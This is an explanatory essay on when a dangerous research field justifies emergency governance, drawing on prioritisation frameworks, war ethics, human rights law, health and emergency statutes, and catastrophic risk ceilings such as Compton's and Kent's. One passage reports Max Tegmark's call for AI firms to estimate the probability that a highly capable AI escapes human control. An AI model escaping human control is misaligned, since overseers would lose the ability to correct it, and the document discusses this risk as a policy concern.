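# When a research field's risks justify emergency governance

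## How an emergency differs from a high priority

A research field is the work of many groups towards related capabilities, rather than a single project, product or accident. Some fields could cause a catastrophe. People have feared one from recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms), research on dangerous pathogens, mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells) and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

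Governments and funders mostly deal with a research field's risks through ordinary prioritisation, giving a problem more or less money, staff and attention through normal procedures, in competition with other problems. In emergency governance, a government temporarily adopts measures that normal rules forbid or delay, such as a compulsory halt, because normal procedures would fail. People who agree that a field is dangerous often disagree about which approach it calls for, and calling the situation an emergency does not settle the matter. When Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on 2 December 2026, no law changed, because only the US president can formally declare one, as Gioino reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026).

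### What a ranking can and cannot deliver

The usual test in ordinary prioritisation looks at how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much of it extra effort would solve) and how neglected it is. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the test around 2013 for a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a formal version, in which the parts multiply:

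$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person or dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra person or dollar}}$$

The terms on the right are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. Their units cancel, leaving the good that one more person or dollar would do.

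In practice people work with scores. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a logarithmic scale on which every two points stand for a factor of ten, so users can add scores instead of multiplying quantities. If solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 1% (14 points), 100 people work on it full time (8 points), and doubling their effort would solve a hundredth of it (4 points), the problem scores 26. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since another 100 people would cut the risk by 1% of that 1%, or 0.01%, and each of them would cut it by 0.0001%, or one part in a million. A problem that scores 28 offers ten times as much per extra person. 80,000 Hours warns that the absolute figures are extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

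The result is a ranking, which funders can also use to divide a budget. Returns usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first, so a sensible funder pays for work on the top problem only until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. This holds even at the highest stakes. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord applied the framework to existential catastrophes (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and according to *A critique of The Precipice*, he began by considering what an ideal global portfolio would look like. Ord also thinks that risks that strike sooner should come before those that strike later. This moves some risks up the list, but the result is still a ranking.

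Good done per extra dollar is a measure for comparing uses of money. It has no threshold above which a different response is due, so no score, however high, amounts to an instruction to stop anyone's work.

A defender of the framework could reply that a campaign for a halt is itself something to spend money on, and that one can estimate its value like that of anything else. So one can. The estimate would help a donor decide whether to fund the campaign. It would not tell a government whether it may compel laboratories to close, which is what the campaign is about. The arithmetic also suits halts badly. The framework fits problems with diminishing returns, as EA Forum notes, whereas the returns to a halt may well increase: if nine laboratories in ten stop and the tenth carries on to the dangerous result, the first nine have achieved rather little. (Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder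 have proposed a variant that can handle increasing returns, but its output is again a measure of cost-effectiveness.)

### What makes a situation an emergency

Prioritisation concerns how much a government should spend, while emergency governance concerns what it may do. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) describes officials breaking with legal rules or established norms, supposedly for a time, and defending this as a necessary response to an exceptional and urgent threat. The rules include individual rights such as free speech and assembly, the separation of powers, and the sovereignty of states. Breaking them is dangerous for the same reason that it is useful. In the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Q&A with Professor Nomi Claire Lazar*, Lazar, a political theorist, calls emergency powers necessary because an urgent threat may require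 powers that nobody would want a government to have from day to day.

Emergency governance can still be lawful, because a legislature can write exceptional powers into law in advance. Astrid Séville, a contributor to the forum by Heupel and colleagues, argues that Germany kept its Covid-19 restrictions within its constitution in this way, under an existing infection-protection act. The powers must be off limits in normal times, and they must lapse. *The Impact of Exceptional Governance Measures* (2025) describes their purpose as a conservative one, which is to deal with a temporary situation so that the normal system of rights and procedures can return. But Heupel and colleagues observe that emergency regimes tend to become normal.

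In *Emergencies and Politics* (2013), the philosopher Tom Sorell defines an emergency as a situation, often unforeseen, with a risk of great harm or loss and a need to act quickly and decisively to avert or limit it. Tanguay-Renaud disagrees with Sorell on many other points but defines the word in nearly the same terms in *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies* (2009).

Both halves of the definition are necessary. According to figures used by 80,000 Hours, cancer accounts for about 8% of all ill-health worldwide and malaria for 2.7%. These harms are enormous and are good reasons to spend money. But a government that neglects cancer research this year can still fund it by ordinary means next year, even though people will terribly have died in the meantime. A grant deadline is very urgent, but missing one isn't serious enough to justify suspending a law.

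Some scholars object to how this definition treats slow harms. In *Slow emergencies*, Anderson, Grove and colleagues use the title phrase for situations that kill by attrition and are hard to perceive, and they argue that such situations call into question which forms of life emergency governance protects. This is a plausible complaint about where attention goes, but a weaker reason for dropping urgency from the definition. A harm that continues for decades can justify vast spending, but it is hard to see how it could by itself justify measures defended only on the grounds that there is no time for anything else.

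Exceptional measures also make sense only while action can still avert or limit the harm. In *Emergency Futures*, Anderson (2017) associates emergencies with exception, urgency and an interval, and with the hope "that time remains and action can make a difference to events".

A further condition, which Sorell's definition does not make explicit, is that somebody should know what to do. Anna Salamon raises it in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, an essay about people who put their ordinary lives on hold because of a danger. Working punishing hours at a dull job makes sense for someone who will otherwise lose their home, because they know that paying the mortgage will solve the problem. When nobody has an accurate idea of the remedy, Salamon thinks it is usually better for people to preserve their general capacities. Although she is writing about individuals, her point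 applies reasonably well to governments. Suspending debate and review makes a government less able to notice mistakes, so it is a poor choice when the government does not know which measure would work.

### An event, a project and a field

At least three different things might be called an emergency in connection with research, and they call for different responses.

The familiar kind of emergency is an event. A virus escapes from a particular laboratory on a particular day, and officials can look for the people who were there. The response may be drastic (isolation, closure), but much of it follows a routine. Sorell describes societies as "domesticating" emergencies by developing drills and specialised services that contain the more familiar harms efficiently, as firefighters do with fires.

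A project or product is less familiar but still manageable. If one AI model turns out to be dangerous, a government has a specific model to examine and can direct an order to the company that built and runs it. The company may resist, and the government may lack the legal power to give the order.

A field can be dangerous because of where it is heading, before it has caused any harm. This is by far the hardest case, because the only evidence is a forecast that somebody will gain a certain capability if the work continues, and that an accident or attack may follow. Until one does, a sceptic can truthfully reply that nothing has happened yet. There is also no single actor to order to stop. The field may consist of hundreds of groups under different governments, many of them in competition, and stopping one may only mean that another reaches the result instead.

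Tanguay-Renaud accuses Sorell of failing to separate two reasons for calling an emergency "public", that it is large and that a government is responsible for dealing with it. Both are often true, but with a research field only the first may apply, since the danger can be worldwide while no government has authority over more than part of the work.

Fields have vague boundaries, and whether one counts as an emergency also depends on how people define it. 80,000 Hours cautions that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, so a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's rank just by redefining it. Similarly, biology is plainly not an emergency, and neither is synthetic biology as a whole, but some narrow line of work within it could be. Anyone who claims that a field is an emergency should therefore specify which work they mean. That definition should cover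 the routes to the danger but exclude harmless research.

### Two fields with the same expected loss

The size of a danger is not enough to make it an emergency, as two hypothetical fields show. In both, researchers are working towards a technical step, and no catastrophe is possible until somebody takes it. After that, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 million people. The expected loss (probability times deaths) is 10,000 deaths a year.

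| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the accident, after the step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year, after the step | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Years until the step | 20 | 1 |
| Years regulators need to act | 2 | 4 |

In Field A, the regulators could do nothing for 18 years and still have their rules in force on the day of the step. In Field B, even if they start today, they will finish three years after the step. During those three years, the chance of an accident is about 0.3%, with an expected loss of 30,000 deaths. The regulators need a tenth of the available time in Field A and four times the available time in Field B. A bigger budget would close the gap in Field B only if it cut their work from four years to one. A halt could also close it by delaying the step for three years.

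Adding up expected loss from today distinguishes the two fields only because their accidents are equally bad. Over the next 20 years, without regulation, Field B has an expected loss of 190,000 deaths and Field A has none. Suppose instead that an accident in Field A would kill a billion people. Its expected loss after the step would then be a million deaths a year, and by year 21 its total would be five times that of Field B. Field A would belong near the top of any list of the world's priorities, but it would not be an emergency, because regulators would still have 18 years to spare.

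A high priority could become an emergency through neglect. If regulators have 20 years to do a job that takes two and let 19 go by, they will have only one year left to do it. Sorell holds that emergencies people have negligently allowed to develop excuse less wrongdoing than unavoidable ones do. On that view, officials who then imposed a compulsory halt would have a weaker excuse than officials surprised by the danger, even though the danger to the public would be just as great.

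Nor do the numbers prove that Field B justifies a halt. They show that normal procedures will be late. Perhaps a 0.3% chance of 10 million deaths is too small to warrant closing laboratories by force, or the research would save more lives than it puts at risk, or a quick voluntary agreement would hold the field back for long enough. And the figures for both fields are stipulations, whereas in a real field people dispute all of them. The case for emergency governance of a real field depends on the answers to five questions:

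1. How probable is the catastrophe?
2. How severe would it be?
3. How soon will it be too late to prevent it?
4. How good is the evidence for those answers?
5. Would ordinary measures be enough?

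## Tests for an emergency in law and ethics

Philosophers, courts and legislatures have been answering versions of these questions for decades, but for wars, coups and epidemics rather than research. Their tests permit very different things. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, asked when an army may deliberately bomb civilians. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an emergency, its head mostly gains the right to advise governments. A research field could therefore fail Walzer's test and still justify milder measures such as closing laboratories, or pass the WHO's test without justifying very much.

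### A danger that is both grave and close

Walzer's main example is Britain's decision in late 1940 to aim its bombers at the centres of German cities. He thinks the rules of war normally forbid such attacks even when they would save lives overall. But he allows an exception, with some hesitation, in what Churchill called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. A defeat expected tomorrow does not qualify if it would only cost the country a border province, nor does the danger that a country may be enslaved in 20 years, since it has time to find another defence.

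On this view, Britain met both conditions for about two years after the fall of France in 1940, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were the only way to attack Germany. The view also requires that no other method offer a reasonable chance of success. By July 1942, Churchill was saying that Russian resistance and American manpower had opened up other possibilities. Walzer concludes that the emergency was over, yet the raids continued until 1945, and the great majority of the German civilians they killed died after the justification had ended.

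Walzer gives one example from research, although in this case the fear of catastrophe sped the work up. Physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress. In Walzer's terms, this ended the physicists' own emergency, but by then other people controlled the programme, and it continued.

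Critics object that an exception for supreme emergencies contradicts the rest of Walzer's theory, which forbids trading innocent lives for good results. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends the exception as consistent with the theory and tightly limited. Its conditions are certainly narrow, but it is much less precise about probability. Walzer declines to estimate how likely a German victory was, and he doubts that different figures would affect the moral argument unless they were very different. That may be reasonable for Britain in 1940, but it doesn't help much with a research field, where one expert may put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000.

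### When normal measures are plainly inadequate

On 21 April 1967 a group of army officers seized power in Greece and suspended ten articles of the constitution. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to set aside some rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and the new government claimed that Greece was in one. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands challenged the claim. In 1969 a sub-commission set out four conditions for such an emergency, in the European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case*:

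1. It must be actual or imminent.
2. Its effects must involve the whole nation.
3. It must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It must be exceptional, in that the normal measures the Convention permits for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The word "imminent" came from the French text of an earlier court judgment. The English text did not include it, but the sub-commission gave it weight because the French text was the authentic one.

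The Greek government had to prove that an emergency existed on the day of the coup, and its evidence was poor. Violence had broken out at two of five demonstrations in Athens that April, and 51 police officers and 17 demonstrators were injured at the worse of the two. In Salonica, the police had cleared an occupied university in a few minutes. The government also listed 23 strikes and stoppages, but eight had lasted four hours or less and only two had lasted more than two days. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected the claim of an emergency because it found no sign that the police had been near the limit of their capacity, and it noted that they had never needed the army's help.

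This is a demanding way to apply the fourth condition. The disorder was real, but the government also had to show that it was too much for the people whose job was to deal with it. If the same approach were applied to research, a government would have to show which regulators it had tried, what they had been unable to do, and why more staff or a new rule would not have been enough.

The European Court of Human Rights has since applied the test less strictly. Its guide to this part of the Convention still cites the fourth condition, but the Court accepts that a crisis confined to one region can count as an emergency and that an emergency can last many years, as the one in Northern Ireland did. It also normally lets national authorities judge whether an emergency exists.

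### Emergencies in health rules and national statutes

The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, defined as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults a committee of experts and then issues nonbinding recommendations to governments.

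In 2024 the members of the World Health Assembly added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", to the *International Health Regulations (2005)*. It came into force in September 2025. The emergency must be caused by a communicable disease that has done, or is at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid and enhanced international action. Because high risk is enough, the Director-General can act before health systems are overwhelmed.

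Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. If an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, ministers may make regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament. The regulations must be urgently needed, existing law must be too slow or too weak, and each provision must be proportionate to the problem. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, because the conditions are strict and there were convenient alternatives.

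The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency and leaves the decision to declare one to the president's judgement. The president names the powers he or she intends to use, which Congress has spread across well over a hundred provisions of other laws. Some of those laws have their own tests. For instance, the law behind most economic sanctions requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

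| Test | Severity | Imminence | Ordinary measures inadequate | Who declares | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer's supreme emergency | Unusual and horrifying, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people | Required | Required: no reasonable chance of another way | Political leaders, whom others judge afterwards | When the danger recedes or another way appears |
| Greek case | Threatens the organised life of the nation | Required, unless the crisis has begun | Required: normal measures plainly inadequate | National government, which must prove its case | When the conditions no longer hold; no fixed date |
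| WHO international emergency | A health risk to other countries | An extraordinary event has happened | Not required, though the event may need a coordinated response | Director-General, after expert advice | Director-General ends it; recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed |
| WHO pandemic emergency | Wide spread, overwhelmed health systems and serious disruption | High risk of these is enough | In part: health systems overwhelmed or at high risk of it | As above | As above |
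| UK Act of 2004 | Serious damage to welfare, environment or security | Has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | Required: existing law too slow or too weak | Ministers, subject to Parliament | Regulations lapse after 30 days, but ministers can make new ones |
| US Act of 1976 | Not defined | Not required | Not required | President | After a year unless renewed; earlier if the president or Congress ends it |

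None of these tests uses a numerical probability. The WHO's new tier comes closest because it uses the term "high risk", but it gives no figure. Such wording helps in a negotiation because governments can agree on it while meaning different things, but the disagreement returns when somebody has to apply the test.

### A field that has harmed nobody

In the earlier hypothetical Field B, the dangerous step is one year away, regulators need four years, and each year after the step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths. So far nobody has died.

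Field B probably meets Walzer's requirement that the danger be horrifying, since ten million people would die. But it clearly fails his requirement that the danger be imminent, because no accident can happen for a year, and after that the average wait for one would be a thousand years.

It fails the first of the four Greek conditions for the same reason. The second and third depend on where people die. If the deaths were spread evenly over the world, a country of 10 million people would lose about 12,000 of them, but its organised life would remain intact. If they all fell in that one country, there would be no community left. The fourth condition is met only if the measures the Convention permits in normal times are inadequate, and it permits a lot. Normal measures look inadequate here because the regulators will be three years late, but a parliament could usually ban a dangerous kind of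 experiment without suspending anybody's human rights, just as it can ban a drug. The halts that biologists have adopted in the past were milder still, since they mostly relied on voluntary agreement or on funding. So a compulsory halt can be fairly ordinary in human rights law even if the scientists it stops see it as an emergency measure.

Field B does not meet the WHO's tests. A pandemic emergency requires a communicable disease, and the field has not produced one. The lower tier is arguably a little wider, because the regulations count any occurrence that creates a potential for disease as an "event". A bold Director-General might apply that definition to a published recipe for a new pathogen, but it is hard to see how a forecast could qualify. The field need not be biological, since the regulations define disease irrespective of its origin or source and so include illness caused by chemicals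 or radiation. They would not cover a danger that does harm other than by making people ill.

British ministers would find it easier to fit Field B under the Act of 2004, which says that a situation threatens human welfare if it "may cause" loss of life. The emergency can therefore be the threatening situation rather than the deaths. Once the technical step was a few weeks off, ministers could plausibly say that such a situation was about to occur. But a three-year halt would take 37 consecutive sets of 30-day regulations, and both Houses would have to approve each set. Parliament passed its main Covid-19 law in under a week, so it could more readily pass a temporary Act to impose the halt, which would defeat the ministers' claim that they needed emergency regulations.

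In the United States, Field B is an emergency if the president declares it one, but it is harder to say what the president could then do. Congress wrote the existing emergency powers for purposes such as sanctions and military construction, not for halting research, which is one reason people have proposed separate emergency shutdown powers for AI.

### When the last chance is near and the harm is not

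Field B fails the two strictest tests because the harm is not imminent. A supporter of a halt could reply that the last chance to prevent the harm is imminent, and that this is what should matter.

This reply has considerable merit. Suppose a rabid dog bites a child. Symptoms usually take weeks or months to appear, and once they do the disease is almost always fatal, but a vaccine given soon after the bite prevents it. Any sensible doctor would treat the child now, even though the illness may be months away. The reason for requiring imminence is presumably that people with plenty of time can find a less drastic solution. If so, the date that matters is the last one on which a solution would work, and that can be long before anyone is hurt.

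Walzer accepts a version of this when he discusses first strikes in war. He rejects the traditional rule that a state must wait until an attack is imminent, and instead requires a "sufficient threat". This consists of a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. His example is Israel's first strike against Egypt in June 1967. Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, but it could keep a large regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel had to call up reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Israel was losing its ability to defend itself even though no attack was imminent.

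Much of this applies to a research field. People are actively working towards the dangerous step, and delay makes it harder to stop them. But scientists do not normally intend to injure anyone, and for Walzer intent is a large part of what separates a legitimate first strike from a preventive war, in which a state attacks people who may never have threatened it. He objects that the hostility in such cases is "prospective and imaginary", and that the people attacked were going about legitimate business. A scientist whose laboratory the government has closed because of a forecast could make the same complaint. It would still have some force, though less than in war, because the scientist has lost some work and not a life.

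The other objection is that anyone can claim a last chance, as the Greek officers in effect did. They argued that the election due in May 1967 would produce a government dominated by Communists, who were committed to eventually taking complete control. By their reasoning, the takeover might be far off, but after the election it would be too late to stop it by normal means. The European Commission of Human Rights considered each step of this argument on its merits. It found that such a government was not certain or even likely, and that nothing suggested the Communists could organise disorder beyond the control of the police.

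It seems right for the law to hear claims that the last chance to act is near without accepting them on trust. Refusing to hear them would rule out action in exactly the cases where waiting is fatal, while accepting them on trust would let any government suspend any right by describing a bad enough future. Anyone making such a claim should therefore have to give a date, explain what becomes impossible after it, and name the ordinary measure that would arrive too late. Other people can check the date, and if it passes and the same person announces a new one, they have reason to trust the second less.

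### Who gets to say so

These tests assume that an emergency is a fact, which officials either report correctly or get wrong. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde questioned that assumption in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitisation theory. They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with sufficient standing presents it as an existential threat to something people value, and an audience accepts this as a reason to set normal rules aside. In their view, calling something an existential threat is a political act because it moves a decision out of ordinary debate. They generally regard this as a loss, and would rather governments dealt with problems through normal politics where possible.

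Threats can be real under this theory, since a pathogen kills people whatever anyone calls it. But because success depends on the audience, a speaker can fail to create a political emergency when the threat is serious, or create one when there is little threat. Churchill did the latter, in Walzer's view. He was already calling Britain's situation a supreme emergency in 1939, when he wanted to lay mines in the waters of neutral Norway, and Walzer thinks there was none at that time. Although Walzer is the best-known defender of the exception, he describes "emergency" and "crisis" as words that prepare people's minds for brutality.

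One safeguard is to ask whether the test would still seem acceptable if an opponent used it, an issue Waldron raises in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*. A government that wants the power to halt foreign research because it might be catastrophic should expect foreign governments to claim the same power over its own research.

Emergencies are also hard to end, because the people in charge can treat any evidence as a reason to continue. Two years after the Greek coup, a senior security official told the European Commission of Human Rights that there was no danger as long as surveillance continued, but that 36 illegal organisations would become active if it stopped. He also produced a list of bombings. By this reasoning, the bombings showed that the measures were still needed, but a lack of bombings would also have justified them, as a sign that they were working. A halt to research would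 raise the same difficulty even more clearly, because there would be no accidents whether the halt had prevented them or had never been necessary.

Legal emergencies can last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. By the middle of 2025, roughly 50 US national emergencies were in force, most of them as the legal basis for sanctions. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. The WHO declared an international emergency over polio in 2014 and was still renewing it in 2025. Some of these emergencies may well have been right to renew each time, since polio, for example, is worth eradicating, but a measure that officials renew for 45 years is no longer a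 temporary departure from normal government.

### Making each renewal harder

American law makes an emergency easier to continue than to end. The president renews it by publishing a notice. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

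In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed making emergencies harder to extend the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority of the legislature voted to extend it by two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". In a chamber of 100 members, 21 could eventually end any emergency by refusing to renew it, so a government would have to keep persuading much of the opposition to support it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for each one after that.

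This is a serious answer to the problem of renewal, and it doesn't require anyone to define an emergency. It does less to limit the first declaration, because legislators are most frightened and least likely to ask questions in the weeks after something terrible has happened. By the time the threshold reaches 80%, the government may have taken actions that can't be undone. A government could also let one emergency lapse and declare another under a different name, unless the courts stopped it. Or it could seek permanent powers through ordinary legislation. France ended its two-year state of emergency over terrorism in 2017 and put several emergency powers into ordinary law the same week.

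One reason the escalator suits research fields badly is that the danger from a field may grow over time. Ackerman had terrorist attacks in mind. Fear peaks after an attack and then fades, so it makes sense for permission to become harder to obtain. If the first extension also lasted two months, a three-year halt in Field B would need 18 votes, and the last 15 would each require 80%. No accident would occur during those three years, and a fifth of the legislators could reasonably begin to doubt that one ever would have. A halt under this rule would probably last for months. It would prevent the harm only if, in that time, the regulators could finish their four years of work or the legislature passed an ordinary law that kept the halt in place.

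## Ceilings on the chance of catastrophe

Emergency law tends to use phrases such as "high risk", but regulators of dangerous industries often use numbers. A risk ceiling is a maximum probability of a given harm that applies whatever the expected benefits. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A manufacturer cannot win approval for a riskier aircraft by showing that it would be unusually useful.

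*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the risk limits that several industries use. It argues that regulators should always consider benefits when setting a ceiling, even if they ignore benefits when applying it. A ceiling therefore differs from the break-even probability in an economic model, which changes with the benefits of each choice.

Many regulators use the same limit for individuals, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Suppose a research field has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. It just meets this limit, since that is exactly the risk it imposes on each person. But in a world of 8.3 billion people the expected loss is

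$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8{,}300{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}300 \text{ deaths a year.}$$

This field would kill nobody in almost every year and then kill everyone in a single year. A limit on individual risk cannot distinguish that from an industry that kills 8,300 scattered people every year, so regulators often set a second limit for accidents that kill many people at once. They agree much less on where to set this second limit. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

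### Arthur Compton's three in a million

In the summer of 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to meet Arthur Compton and discuss whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton ran the Chicago laboratory developing reactors to make plutonium. Another physicist, Edward Teller, had suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction around the world. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought further experiments were necessary to rule this out.

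The famous number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. According to the passage in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculation put the chance slightly lower, Buck wrote, and the project continued. (Later accounts often garble the figure. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which would be a limit nine times stricter.)

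Probably nobody ever applied such a limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent thinks Compton probably did make the remark, since Compton never corrected Buck, but cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the analysis in 1946, the year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but put no number on it.

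Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". When another scientist revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s, Bethe had replied in a letter quoted by Inside Science that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible".

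Bethe had good theoretical reasons for saying so, but by the test in July 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke say that scientists therefore could not yet rule out ignition. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

So the best-known ceiling on the chance of human extinction may be only a remark about a calculation that nobody has found. It still shows what risk a senior scientist said he would have accepted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Germany had already surrendered by then, and Kent notes that the figure caused no controversy when Buck published it.

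In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, called on AI companies to make a comparable calculation: the "Compton constant", or the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). His own calculations gave a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would threaten human existence. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

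But Compton's three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, whereas the Compton constant is an estimate of the risk. A company that has calculated the constant must still decide how high is too high. A 90% risk is obviously too high, but a company that arrives at 0.1% might well describe the risk as small, even though it would mean 8.3 million expected deaths if losing control killed everyone.

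### Deriving a ceiling from ordinary safety rules

Kent tried to work out what the limit should be, using the case of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Around 1999 some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it consumed the Earth. The theoretical arguments against this are strong, and if current theory is right the risk is exactly zero. Physicists also pointed to evidence from nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter.

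From such facts, one group of physicists calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. Another group gave several bounds, the most cautious being 1 in 100,000. The true risk could be far lower than any of these. But Kent argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

With 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 1 in 50 million meant 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 meant 60,000. Kent thinks it is clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He then assumes that people are averse to risk and that the loss of many lives together is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. If both assumptions are right, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

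The physicist Álvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The group that studied the Moon first said that a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the comment after Kent objected. One can reasonably question the multiplication, because a remote chance of extinction is very different from 120 certain deaths. But anyone who thinks the remote chance of extinction is much less bad has to explain why a death should count for less when everybody else dies too.

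Kent gets from here to a ceiling by borrowing an existing rule:

1. Britain's radiation protection board did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of certain accidents at a nuclear waste site, which might typically kill about five people.
2. The world's population was about a billion times larger than five.
3. If every death counts equally, the limit for killing everyone should therefore be a billion times lower, at $10^{-15}$ a year, or one in a million billion.

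This counts only people who are alive now. Kent also makes a deliberately crude estimate of how many future people extinction would prevent from living. He assumes a steady population of 10 billion, with lifespans of 100 years, for the billion years that the Earth has left:

$$\frac{10^{10}\text{ people} \times 10^{9}\text{ years}}{10^{2}\text{ years per life}} = 10^{17}\text{ lives.}$$

That is 10 million times the present population, so the ceiling falls by the same factor, to $10^{-22}$ a year. He notes in support that the radiation board wanted people at any time in the future to be protected at least as well as people today. But he concedes that it is unclear who loses when people never come into existence.

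| Limit on the chance of extinction | Probability | Expected deaths among 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit, for one test | 3 in a million | 24,900 |
| The usual limit for individuals, applied to everyone at once | 1 in a million a year | 8,300 a year |
| "Asteroid test" | About 1 in a billion a year | About 8 a year |
| Kent, from radiation rules | Well below $10^{-15}$ a year | Below 0.00001 a year |
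| Kent, counting future lives | Well below $10^{-22}$ a year | Below a trillionth a year |

Supporters of the rival "asteroid test", which people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed, would accept an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids. Kent says that many thoughtful people find this reasonable, but he does not. The fact that nearly everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, in which case the natural risk is not fixed.

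A more practical objection is that no experiment could meet such strict limits. Kent replies that physicists could have lowered the bounds on the collider's risk considerably through more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments, and that a policy which proved impossible to apply consistently would need to be reconsidered. This reply is reasonable for a limit of $10^{-10}$ but weak for one of $10^{-22}$, which is far below the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, an earlier paper by Kent, describes even a one-in-a-million chance of error as alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

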